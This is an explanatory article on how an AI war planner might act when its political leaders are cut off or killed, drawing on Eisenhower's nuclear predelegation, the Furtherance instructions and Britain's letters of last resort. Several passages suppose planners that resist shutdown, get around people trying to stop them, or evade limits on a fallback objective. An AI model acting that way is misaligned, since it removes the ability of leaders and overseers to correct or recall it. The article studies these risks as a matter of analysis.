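# AI war planners when political leaders are unreachable or killed

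## The problem of an AI planner with nobody to ask

An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes or directs military operations to pursue aims that political leaders have set. Suppose one is directing an air campaign, and on the twelfth night the enemy offers a ceasefire through a neutral embassy. A strike on the enemy's main power station is due in ninety minutes. The planner asks the cabinet whether the offer changes the target list. The cabinet answered earlier questions within ten minutes, but after half an hour it has not answered this one. By then the planner has sent the question four times over three links, and the bombers are in the air. It cannot tell whether a cable has failed or the cabinet is dead.

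### Why a planner would ask at all

A planner's principal is the person or body whose aims it serves and whose orders it accepts, in this case the cabinet. The simplest way to build a planner would be to write down the cabinet's aims once and have the machine pursue them as far as it can, treating the text as final. This is called fixed-goal optimization. Its problem is that no cabinet can write down everything it cares about. "Destroy the enemy's ability to make war" does not mention the hospital on the same grid as the radar factory, or a ceasefire offer that nobody foresaw. Such a planner has no reason to ask about either. It also has a reason to get around anyone who tries to stop it, because it cannot reach its goal if it is stopped.

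Designers who worry about this would rather the planner treat its written aims as evidence of what the cabinet wants, stay unsure about the rest, and ask when an answer could change the plan. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the 2016 result behind this idea. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a learning system can be unsure of its reward in such a way that, when a human tries to shut it down, it tends to conclude that shutdown serves its goal. But later work found that resistance to shutdown can return if designers specify the uncertainty badly, and that too much uncertainty makes the system worse at its job.

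Deference means asking the principal, or waiting for its decision, instead of acting on one's own estimate. Critch and Krueger add that a system may have to defer even when it believes it knows better. They compare such a system to a doctor who is sure that a bedridden patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him first, even though she expects him to refuse. But this patient is awake. When a patient is unconscious, doctors instead follow rules about next of kin, advance directives and emergencies.

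An AI planner that defers to political leaders also needs them to be able to respond. Asking them a question is worth the delay only if they might reply. Similarly, the lack of a stop order is informative only if somebody could have sent one. If the cabinet is watching a strike and doesn't stop it, that is some evidence that it does not object. The planner also receives no stop order when the cabinet is dead, but then the silence is not evidence of anything.

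An office assistant system called Electric Elves had to handle an everyday version of this problem. Researchers at the University of Southern California used it for six months to schedule meetings, order meals and find presenters. As Critch and Krueger recount, its mathematical model weighed how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely a reply was at a given moment, the harm from delay, and the benefit or harm of changing the arrangements. Electric Elves could pass a decision to whoever seemed likely to make it well and soon, and its mistakes presumably did little harm. A war planner could weigh the same factors, but it could not use them to choose who decides, because a cabinet's authority over a war can be transferred only by law.

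The planner also cannot simply switch itself off. A system that suddenly stops controlling a car or an aircraft may kill people, so Critch and Krueger prefer to speak of a handoff, in which control passes to a human or another system that can carry on safely. In the air campaign, the generals may well be alive and able to take over the bombers, but they still cannot say whether the state accepts the ceasefire.

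### Five kinds of silence

Loss of contact is any state in which the principal cannot answer in time. At least five different situations fit that description, and a response that suits one can be disastrous in another.

The mildest case is a broken communications link. The cabinet is alive and in office, and may be sending orders that do not arrive. It still holds authority, so the planner should not look for another principal. The planner should try other channels and delay any action that can wait. Continuing to follow the last orders may not be cautious, because the cabinet could have accepted the ceasefire forty minutes ago.

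If the prime minister is alive but unconscious, the communications link works but the prime minister can't answer. An aide who feels sure of what the prime minister would say may reply instead. The planner needs a lawful declaration that the prime minister is unfit and that a deputy is acting. It should not make that finding itself, because a machine allowed to decide when its leader is unfit has the power to dismiss its leader. The prime minister may also wake up the next day, and could then reverse a pause but not a bombing.

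The death of a principal with a clear successor is the easiest case in law. Authority passes to the successor, the person or body that lawfully takes over from the principal, and the planner has to find that person or body, verify their identity and ask the question again. The case is still awkward for the planner because months of answers have taught it the previous leader's preferences, such as how many civilian deaths that leader would tolerate for a given target. The new leader may have different preferences, and only those now count. A well-built planner should therefore become less sure of its aims on the day of a succession and ask more questions.

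Two ministers may each have a plausible legal claim to command and send the planner contradictory orders about the power station. It seems better for the planner to refuse new attacks on behalf of either until the country's own institutions have decided who is in charge. If it obeyed the claimant more likely to be legitimate, it would give that minister control of an air force and could end up settling the succession by force. But a policy of refusing would let an enemy stop new attacks by manufacturing a second claimant.

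There may also be no government left. The population would remain, probably with some mayors and colonels, and a new government might form in a month, but until then nobody could give a binding answer on a ceasefire for the state. Repeating the question would be useless, so whatever the planner does next will follow from something people wrote beforehand.

For the first hour, most of these cases look alike to the planner. If it mistakes a broken communications link for the death of the country's leaders, it may wage war on behalf of a cabinet that is trying to end it. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will wait for an order that will never come while the enemy destroys the forces it was directing. The enemy can jam links and forge messages, and will encourage whichever mistake is more useful.

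### Decapitation and the always/never dilemma

Leaders may be unreachable because of a decapitation strike, in which an attacker tries to kill them or cut them off from their forces. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed in such a strike in 2026. These strikes are attractive when only a few people can order retaliation, because an attacker who reaches them first may escape it.

Nuclear planners have faced this problem for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver gave it its standard name, the "always/never dilemma," which he described as central to nuclear command and control in testimony to the US Senate (Feaver 2017). As summarized in War on the Rocks, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a lawful order. Deterrence depends on the "always" because an enemy must expect retaliation even after a surprise attack. The "never" guards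 against accidents and unauthorized officers. Almost any device that helps meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that needs a code from the president prevents a rogue colonel from launching, but it also prevents a loyal colonel from launching if the president has just died.

A state that fears decapitation can protect the "always" in several ways. One is to fire early. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, explains that the United States developed the ability to respond while still under attack, before it loses the bulk of its nuclear forces, its command system and even its president. That means acting on a warning that could be false, and he argues that an option to respond later would make everyone safer. Another is predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use force under stated conditions, without a further order. Killing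 the leaders then achieves less, but more people hold the power to launch, each working from a partial picture and perhaps under extreme stress. States also maintain arrangements for continuity of government, so that some lawful authority survives the loss of the leaders. These do the least harm to the "never", but they take time, and the forces must be able to confirm that an order comes from the surviving authority.

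Feaver warned the senators that every fix may have side effects that people understand only after thoroughly exercising the system. Only a war would fully exercise nuclear command, so some side effects may not be understood before then.

The dilemma carries over to a conventional campaign under an AI planner. A planner that stops whenever its cabinet stops responding fails the "always" requirement, and it gives the enemy reason to believe that one well-aimed missile will end the campaign. A planner that keeps fighting by its own estimate fails the "never" requirement. The obvious fix is a fallback objective, an aim or rule that the planner follows when it loses contact. This is close to predelegation, with a machine in the subordinate's place. A human officer with such authority can look at an unforeseen situation and decide that the dead leader never meant the order to apply to it. Whether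 a planner could do the same depends on how much uncertainty about its orders its designers have left in it.

### What military planning AI does in late 2026

As far as public sources show, no state has put an AI in charge of a war. The United States does use software on a large scale to find targets, rank them and draft options for people to approve.

The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. A Pentagon official told a conference that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Another official at the conference credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four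 minutes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on the first day of the campaign, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets. Maven probably no longer uses Claude. Anthropic had tried to enforce limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon cleared other vendors for its most secret networks in May and by September was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

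Newer projects cover more of military planning than targeting. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, announced a project called Agent Network, which covers everything from campaign planning to the execution of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps between finding a target and hitting it. The launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* that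 concerns about the power and governance of such agents persisted. A separate project, Thunderforge, supplies planning agents to the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Its contractor, Scale AI, advertises faster planning in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but the figure is the vendor's own.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well all this works. The Pentagon set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of Agent Network and its sister projects. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

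Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on human approval, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive applies to weapons, and a program that drafts a target list for a general to sign may not count as one. First Amendment Watch reported that in June President Trump ordered an update to the directive and the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update was due within 90 days, and the Small Wars Journal (2026) expected it might loosen the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones.

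The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in it or terminate it, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In mid-October this was still a draft. The full House had passed its own version of the bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still relied on the committee's text for the Senate version.

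Witnesses told Congress in September that human sign-off may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Fluent recommendations with precise coordinates are likely to encourage it. The Department of War's strategy, however, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

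If a government vanished in the middle of a campaign today, human commanders would decide what to do, and the software would keep giving them options. An AI planner would have to make that decision only if states let software direct operations too fast for people to follow. No state has announced a plan to do that, but the pressure for speed pushes in that direction. The draft safeguards cover the operator at the console, but not the case where the operator's superiors are gone.

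### The two questions

When political leaders cannot answer, an AI planner could stop, carry on with its last orders, switch to defense only, hand control to whichever officers remain, or strike back. States have already chosen among options like these for their human forces and, in a few cases, for machines.

There is also good reason to fear that a fallback objective turns the planner back into the fixed-goal optimizer its designers set out to avoid, because the objective takes effect exactly when nobody can correct it. Leaving the planner unsure of what its leaders would have wanted does not obviously help. If a planner has ten guesses about those wishes, expects never to learn more, and maximizes expected value, it will choose whatever scores best on the weighted average of the ten, which is itself a single fixed objective.

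Those on the other side hope that a fallback can be too limited to be dangerous. It might permit only defense. Its authority might expire at a set time or under a set condition unless someone renews it, or be subject to recall, an order from a legitimate authority that stops action already under way. A planner under these limits still has a written goal. It is unclear whether the limits would hold when a capable planner has a reason to get around them, and whether a state that expects a decapitation strike would agree to them.

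## Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave a handful of generals and admirals permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not get a decision from him in time. The permission included an expiry condition and a provision for recall. Officials kept the details secret until 1998 and still withhold some of them.

### From air defense to retaliation

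Eisenhower first gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons for defense against Soviet bombers. In 1954 he asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel on how technology could strengthen American defenses. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) recounts that in February 1955 the panel recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defense and authorizing the military in advance to fire them. Crews would have so little time to shoot at the bombers that they might not be able to reach the president first. The panel expected warheads exploding at high altitude to do little harm to people below. Until Eisenhower signed the authorization on April 18, 1956, any use of a nuclear weapon had needed his explicit permission.

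Eisenhower meant the permission to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defense, told a magazine that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without asking anybody. He thought he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

Officials were soon drafting a broader permission that covered attacking the Soviet Union as well as destroying bombers over American territory. *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft that let a commander act if he could not get a decision from the president, or if he judged that there was no time to get one. The second condition is much looser because it applies even when the commander can contact the president. In May, two State Department officials advised their secretary, John Foster Dulles, to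 accept advance authority for Strategic Air Command, the main American bomber force, in case a nuclear attack cut it off from the president (*Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smith and Bowie, 1957). Eisenhower approved the broader authorization a week later, on May 22, 1957.

The advance permission could not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. Dulles feared that allied governments would hear of the instructions and try to restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower had the drafters require commanders defending American forces abroad to respect any agreement with the host country. He approved a general text early in 1959 and kept revising it until May 1960.

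Individual versions for the commanders followed in late 1959. They went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). William Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) says there were others. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor.

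### The instructions, clause by clause

The Office of the Historian has published the version for Strategic Air Command, with many gaps, as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It allows the commander to "expend" nuclear weapons when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or by someone empowered to act for him. The memorandum lists three uses: defending American territory and nearby waters against attack by sea, defending American forces abroad, and retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States. The 1956 authorization already covered defense against attack by air.

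The drafters defined an attack as a major assault that posed an "immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces. James Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an analysis of the August 1958 draft for the White House, found that a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged would count as an attack. An unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft would count as Soviet or Chinese, though Lay asked whether it might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country. For forces overseas, the approved text excluded "minor" incidents and required an attack on "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", as the National Security Archive (2001) quotes it.

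The permission covered some conventional attacks. Burr explains that the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery. Only the clause on retaliation for an attack on the United States required that the enemy's attack be nuclear, and it allowed a response only against "the enemy identified as responsible".

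That attack also had to have "in fact occurred, as authenticated through prescribed procedures as approved by the President". The released text for Strategic Air Command does not include the procedures. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know such an attack had taken place, and the memorandum required commanders to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

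After an attack on the United States or on forces abroad, a senior commander also had to "make every effort" to consult the president or his successor, as far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command" (National Security Archive). A commander under fire could therefore decide that he had no time left to keep trying. The Atlantic commander had to work out beforehand every possible way of making contact and be ready to use it. Under his instructions, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only when "you have established by the procedures outlined above that communications are impossible." The drafters probably meant this as a restraint, but it also let him treat a failure to make contact as evidence of an attack.

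If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The February 1957 draft limited any use to the necessary number and size of weapons and to necessary military targets.

The authority was also "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or whoever was acting for him. The released text sets no time limit, so the authority would never lapse if communication with a president or successor were never restored.

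The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, since a bomber takes hours to arrive and contact might return in the meantime. Missiles could not be recalled. The chief of staff of the Air Force drew the same distinction in 1958 in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. After a doubtful radar warning, he would launch bombers but hold back missiles in case the alarm proved false.

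Censors have removed much of the rest. They cut the Atlantic text after the words "you may not expend nuclear weapons for". The memorandum for Strategic Air Command describes a failure of contact between the president and the Pentagon, but the text after "In such circumstances," is cut. The version for Europe, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, is missing even its subject line. Burr reports that in 2001 a Defense Department representative apparently opposed full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

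### Permission and duty

Most of the released wording permits a commander to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions but does not order him to. Even when an attack meets those conditions, he can hold fire if he decides that it was a blunder or that waiting another hour would do little harm. Under a duty to fire, he could judge only whether the conditions had been met.

Eisenhower relied on that judgment but still worried about what the text would let officers do. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would suddenly decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937 without starting a war, as exactly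 the kind of incident he did not want anyone to build up into a major attack. If China attacked, he could imagine hitting the bases that threatened American forces, but not striking the city of Chungking with big weapons.

Eisenhower's deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, replied that the general text set out principles and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower let the matter pass but did not sign that day. In November 1959 he was still pressing the Pentagon to avoid language that might give commanders "license", and he wanted its officials to meet the commanders in person so that they all understood the letter and spirit of the text in the same way. He saw that no draft could cover the "infinite variety" of possible situations, so he chose a few officers he trusted and made sure they knew what he meant.

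An AI planner might treat permission as a duty. A planner that maximizes an objective takes any permitted action that scores higher than waiting. If its designers gave it Eisenhower's text as a set of permissions and "preserve the fleet" as a goal, it would fire whenever firing improved the fleet's chances, including in response to the torpedoed carrier. Doubt about what the president had meant could give it a reason to hold back.

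### A radio outage in the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 as a RAND Corporation analyst. He said that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, had passed his authority to the Seventh Fleet and various other commanders, who had passed it further down. In *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), he recalled that communications failed for "part of every day" while he was there. Communications later improved, he added, "but the delegations never changed".

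Ellsberg said that a major at Kunsan, South Korea, had 12 planes in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them to targets in Russia and China. A Mal Warwick on Books review of Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* describes how such an officer could have started a nuclear war. If an atmospheric disturbance cut off his communications, he might have assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked American bases.

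Eisenhower had not intended anything like this. The authorization behind his instructions let authority pass only as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. That included the commander of the Seventh Fleet but not a major at an airfield, who ranked far lower. Eisenhower wanted to approve each transfer himself, even to commanders at the permitted level, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe.

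Ellsberg's account is hard to check. He lost the nuclear documents he had meant to leak, and nearly everyone else he wrote about has died. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein rates Ellsberg's memory highly and notes that he worked from extensive notes made in the 1970s, but still wants other evidence for the most important claims. But the story stayed much the same over forty years. A 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (Papers Past), already includes the major, the 12 planes and the size of the bombs.

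The 1959 instructions required both an attack on the United States and a loss of contact before a commander could retaliate. But the Atlantic text let him infer the attack once he had established that communications were impossible. If Ellsberg was right, and the Pacific commanders followed a similar rule, an ordinary radio outage could have met both conditions, and outages were far more common than attacks. Trying every channel would have given some protection, though less if one disturbance silenced several of them together.

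Passing the authority down made this worse. Felt had to judge whether he could reach Washington, while an officer three levels below him had to judge whether he could reach his own superior. That link could fail while the president was alive and talking to Felt. Each added level therefore brought another link whose failure someone might mistake for the start of a war. An AI planner's fallback could have the same flaw if lost contact alone triggered it. It would also need evidence of an attack from a source independent of the broken link, such as instruments that detect a nuclear explosion.

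### Furtherance, a fallback that leaders rewrote

John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, code-named "Furtherance", in March 1964. He understood it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

Furtherance was for a war in which the president had been killed or could not be found and no successor could be reached. Commanders could then launch an all-out attack on the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). General Andrew Goodpaster, a senior Pentagon officer, clarified in March 1964 that the bloc meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. China would be a target even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. The released parts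 of the 1959 text let commanders retaliate only against the enemy responsible. Either the 1964 version was broader than Johnson realized, or the wider attack was already in passages that are still censored or in the war plan that commanders would have carried out.

A living president had more choice under the main nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which by then offered him five options and let him exempt China or individual countries in eastern Europe from attack. The fallback left out these exemptions, so the response would have been least selective when no elected leader could correct it. A 1961 estimate put casualties from a full attack under the plan at 71 percent of the population in Soviet cities and 53 percent in Chinese cities.

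On October 14, 1968, Johnson's advisers asked him to change the instructions. Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, explained that under the existing instructions, if the United States was attacked, a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China "was ordered", according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). He proposed letting commanders respond against only one country, and in a limited way if the attack was small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would also be split into two documents, the second being a guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old version, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

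Clifford's word "ordered" suggests that commanders had a duty to fire. The National Security Archive's later account describes an authority they "could" use, while *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) calls the response nearly automatic. The accounts also differ on what would have triggered the response. In the 2018 account, commanders had to confirm nuclear explosions on American soil, but Clifford's second change makes sense only if the plan also called for a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Censors have removed most of the 1964 instructions, so the released record does not settle either question.

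Furtherance set a fallback objective that was badly out of line with what the leaders wanted, because it tied the size of the response to the president's absence rather than to what the enemy had done. It went unchanged for four years, even though the commandant of the Marine Corps had objected as early as 1960 that it was unfair to strike China if China had done nothing. The mistake did no harm because the leaders were still alive to find it. Had the fallback taken effect, the people with the authority to rewrite it would have been dead or unreachable. The designers of an AI planner would face the same difficulty, so they would need to have leaders review the fallback while there is no emergency, against cases such as an accidental launch or an attack by only one of two enemies.

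Delegation continued after the revision. In November 1968 the Pentagon sent the new instructions to the commanders, including the one in the Pacific. The instructions set out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if a commander was unavailable. It is still unclear what Johnson's advisers meant by a "limited response".

### Does predelegation make a state safer?

Defenders of advance permission have a strong argument that an enemy gains little from a decapitation strike if surviving commanders can still retaliate. The president's communications were also fragile. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* describes an official history that reports earlier analyses in which high-altitude explosions could paralyze the links and cut warning of an attack to as little as seven minutes. Even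 Ellsberg, who did much to expose the dangers of delegation, accepted that "there has to be delegation of authority and capability to launch", according to a review published by the Arms Control Association.

Secrecy weakened the argument, however. A surviving commander could have retaliated even if Moscow didn't know of his authority, but that authority could deter Soviet leaders only if they knew or suspected that he had it. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

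Advance permission weakens civilian control. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Two years later Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to launch, but in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

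The argument from decapitation supports a much narrower permission than the one American commanders held. Killing the president loses most of its reward if some protected senior officer can retaliate after a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States, against the country that made it. The permission did not also need to allow an attack on China for something the Soviet Union did, or give a major in Korea authority of his own. These additions brought much of the danger and probably little extra deterrence. A sudden conventional invasion of Europe is a harder case. Eisenhower thought the threat of a nuclear reply helped to deter one, and a commander about to lose his army might have had no time to ask for permission. Johnson's advisers later judged that the danger of starting a nuclear war this way was greater.

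It is not publicly known whether any predelegation remains in force. Research by Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, indicates that it lasted at least until the late 1980s. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a December 2017 email, released by US Strategic Command, that bases the authority to release nuclear weapons on the laws about who may exercise a president's powers. That would make it important to find a lawful successor, though it does not rule out secret instructions in case none can be found.

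## The British prime minister's sealed letters to submarine commanders

A British prime minister decides in advance what the country's nuclear submarines should do if an attack wipes out the government. The prime minister writes the decision by hand in a letter to the captain of each of the four submarines that carry Trident missiles. At least one of these submarines is always on patrol. The letter may contain an order, whereas Eisenhower's permission let American commanders decide for themselves.

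### From Downing Street to the safe

Cabinet Office staff first brief a new prime minister on the options, according to *United Kingdom* (2019) by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear command until 2014. The head of the armed forces explains what the missiles can do. Lord Guthrie, who briefed Tony Blair in 1997, recalls that Blair "went quite quiet" (Forces News, *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*).

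The prime minister then writes four identical letters. According to Sengupta's *Gavin Williamson tours top secret nuclear base hours before being sacked*, Theresa May wrote hers behind a locked door, shredded her notes and drafts, and handed the sealed envelopes to officials waiting outside. On board, the letter is kept in a small safe inside a larger one, next to the key that the captain turns to permit a launch.

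When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office have both said they keep no old letters. Historians will therefore never be able to check what any prime minister wrote.

Nobody can replace the letter on a submarine at sea. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on a naval history blog, Blair was irritated that one boat had sailed with his predecessor's letter just before he took office. Liz Truss was prime minister for 50 days in 2022, when patrols lasted about 130 days, so her letter probably never went to sea. A Cabinet Office brief from 1983, written in case that year's election brought in a new prime minister, stated that Margaret Thatcher's instructions would then "cease to be operative".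 It is not public what a captain on patrol was supposed to do with the old letter. A commodore told Sengupta's press party that there were contingency plans for a change of prime minister during a patrol, but the article does not describe them.

### The people who come before the letter

The letter matters only if the prime minister and any deputies cannot be reached. Only the prime minister can authorize a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies who can decide if the prime minister dies. Under the 1983 brief, quoted at length in Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), the First Deputy would be in Whitehall to cover the prime minister's absences. The Second Deputy would go to naval headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of London, and take over if contact with the other two was lost.

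The PEBBLE groups were the backup to the deputies. They were small sets of ministers and officials who would scatter around the country before a nuclear attack. Each was an "embryo central government". If London and the deputies were gone, the senior surviving minister would control the missile submarines. In peacetime the ministers did not know that officials had picked them.

These plans depended on advance warning, because the deputies were to take up their posts while tension was rising and the PEBBLE groups had to leave London before the bombs fell. The letter covers a surprise attack, which could come before anyone had moved.

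The Royal Air Force had a different fallback. The head of its Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any political authority. According to the brief, his bombers could survive only by taking off, and would then soon run out of fuel. The submarines could stay hidden, so the government saw no need to give the head of the navy's fleet the same power. Leaders could also consider how long an AI planner's forces can safely wait when deciding how much authority to give it. A planner whose forces can hide safely for a month needs much less freedom to act alone than one whose airfields are under attack.

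### How a captain would know

The 1983 brief describes two sealed envelopes. A captain was to open the first if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. The fleet commander's instructions inside set out when to open the second, which was from the prime minister. Those instructions are still secret, so it is not publicly known whether silence alone was enough for a captain to open the prime minister's letter.

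Responding to silence with a list of further checks is better than treating it as proof of an attack, which would give a captain permission to fire even if contact was lost because a transmitter had failed. Gower calls the checks "most complex and exhaustive" and says they take a considerable time. The captain has to make them by listening, because an enemy could find a submarine that transmitted.

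One reported check is whether the BBC is still on the air. The claim comes chiefly from the historian Peter Hennessy, who wrote in a preface quoted by The Independent that a captain's final check would be to tune in to *Today*, the morning news program on BBC Radio 4, for "a highly secret number of days". In his later book *The Secret State*, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), he calls it only one of the last tests. Robert Forsyth, a former second in command and then captain in Britain's earlier Polaris missile submarines, wrote in the comments on Gower's paper that listening to the BBC was intrinsic to checking whether Britain was under attack. Gower replied that it was "anecdotally just one of the factors" in the fleet commander's instructions. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on alert in 2004 when a power cut silenced Radio 4 for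 15 minutes, but that is hard to reconcile with a check that lasts for days.

Radio 4's long-wave service, the one usually linked to the story, closed in the summer of 2026, according to Naval Gazing. The blog's author does not know what captains listen for now. The closure shows that any such signal can disappear for reasons unrelated to war. An enemy could also imitate the signal to keep the letter sealed, a possibility the blog's readers joked about.

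### The options, and the evidence for them

In the usual account, the prime minister has four choices: retaliate, do not retaliate, let the captain use his own judgment, or place the submarine under the command of an ally, the United States or Australia. Farley (2008) reports this list from *The Human Button*, a BBC radio program on which Hennessy worked. A "veteran nuclear planner" gave Hennessy a different list of four for *The Secret State*. It omits the order not to retaliate and counts the United States and Australia as separate choices.

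No public document shows which list is right. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed that it holds information about the options but refused to release it on national security grounds (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*). Gower dismisses every published account of the letters' contents as fiction. Gower also dates the arrangement to Britain's first missile submarines in the late 1960s, while Forsyth remembers the letters arriving later.

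Official papers and statements confirm that the letters exist. For 1983, they also confirm the two envelopes, the four-hour rule and the deputies. The reported list of options comes from what insiders told Hennessy and the BBC. No public evidence shows that a prime minister has to choose from a list, and he or she could presumably write a page of conditions instead.

### What Callaghan and Healey said

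James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister to have spoken publicly about his choice, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. He told the BBC that using the weapons would mean the deterrent had failed, but that if things reached the point "where it was, I felt, necessary to do it", he would have done it. People usually take this to mean that his letter ordered retaliation, but his answer depends on what he would have felt at the time, which a letter written beforehand could not convey.

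Denis Healey was defense secretary in the 1960s and one of the deputies who would have decided in the prime minister's place. He told the same program that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. According to Farley, Healey hid this view during exercises to keep his job. He and Callaghan sat in the same cabinets for years, so whether Britain retaliated could have depended on which of them survived.

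Healey's secrecy also preserved the deterrent. Gower argues that the letter deters an attacker whatever is in it, because no attacker can rule out an order to retaliate. A prime minister can therefore write "do not retaliate" without weakening the deterrent, as long as the order stays secret. Jeremy Corbyn gave up that advantage by announcing, as leader of the opposition, that he would never authorize the use of nuclear missiles.

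An AI planner's fallback would be difficult to keep as secret as the letters. May could shred her drafts, but engineers have to test software, and whoever tests the fallback learns what it does. An enemy who stole a copy of the planner could also find out, by simulating a loss of contact with its leaders.

### A choice made before the facts

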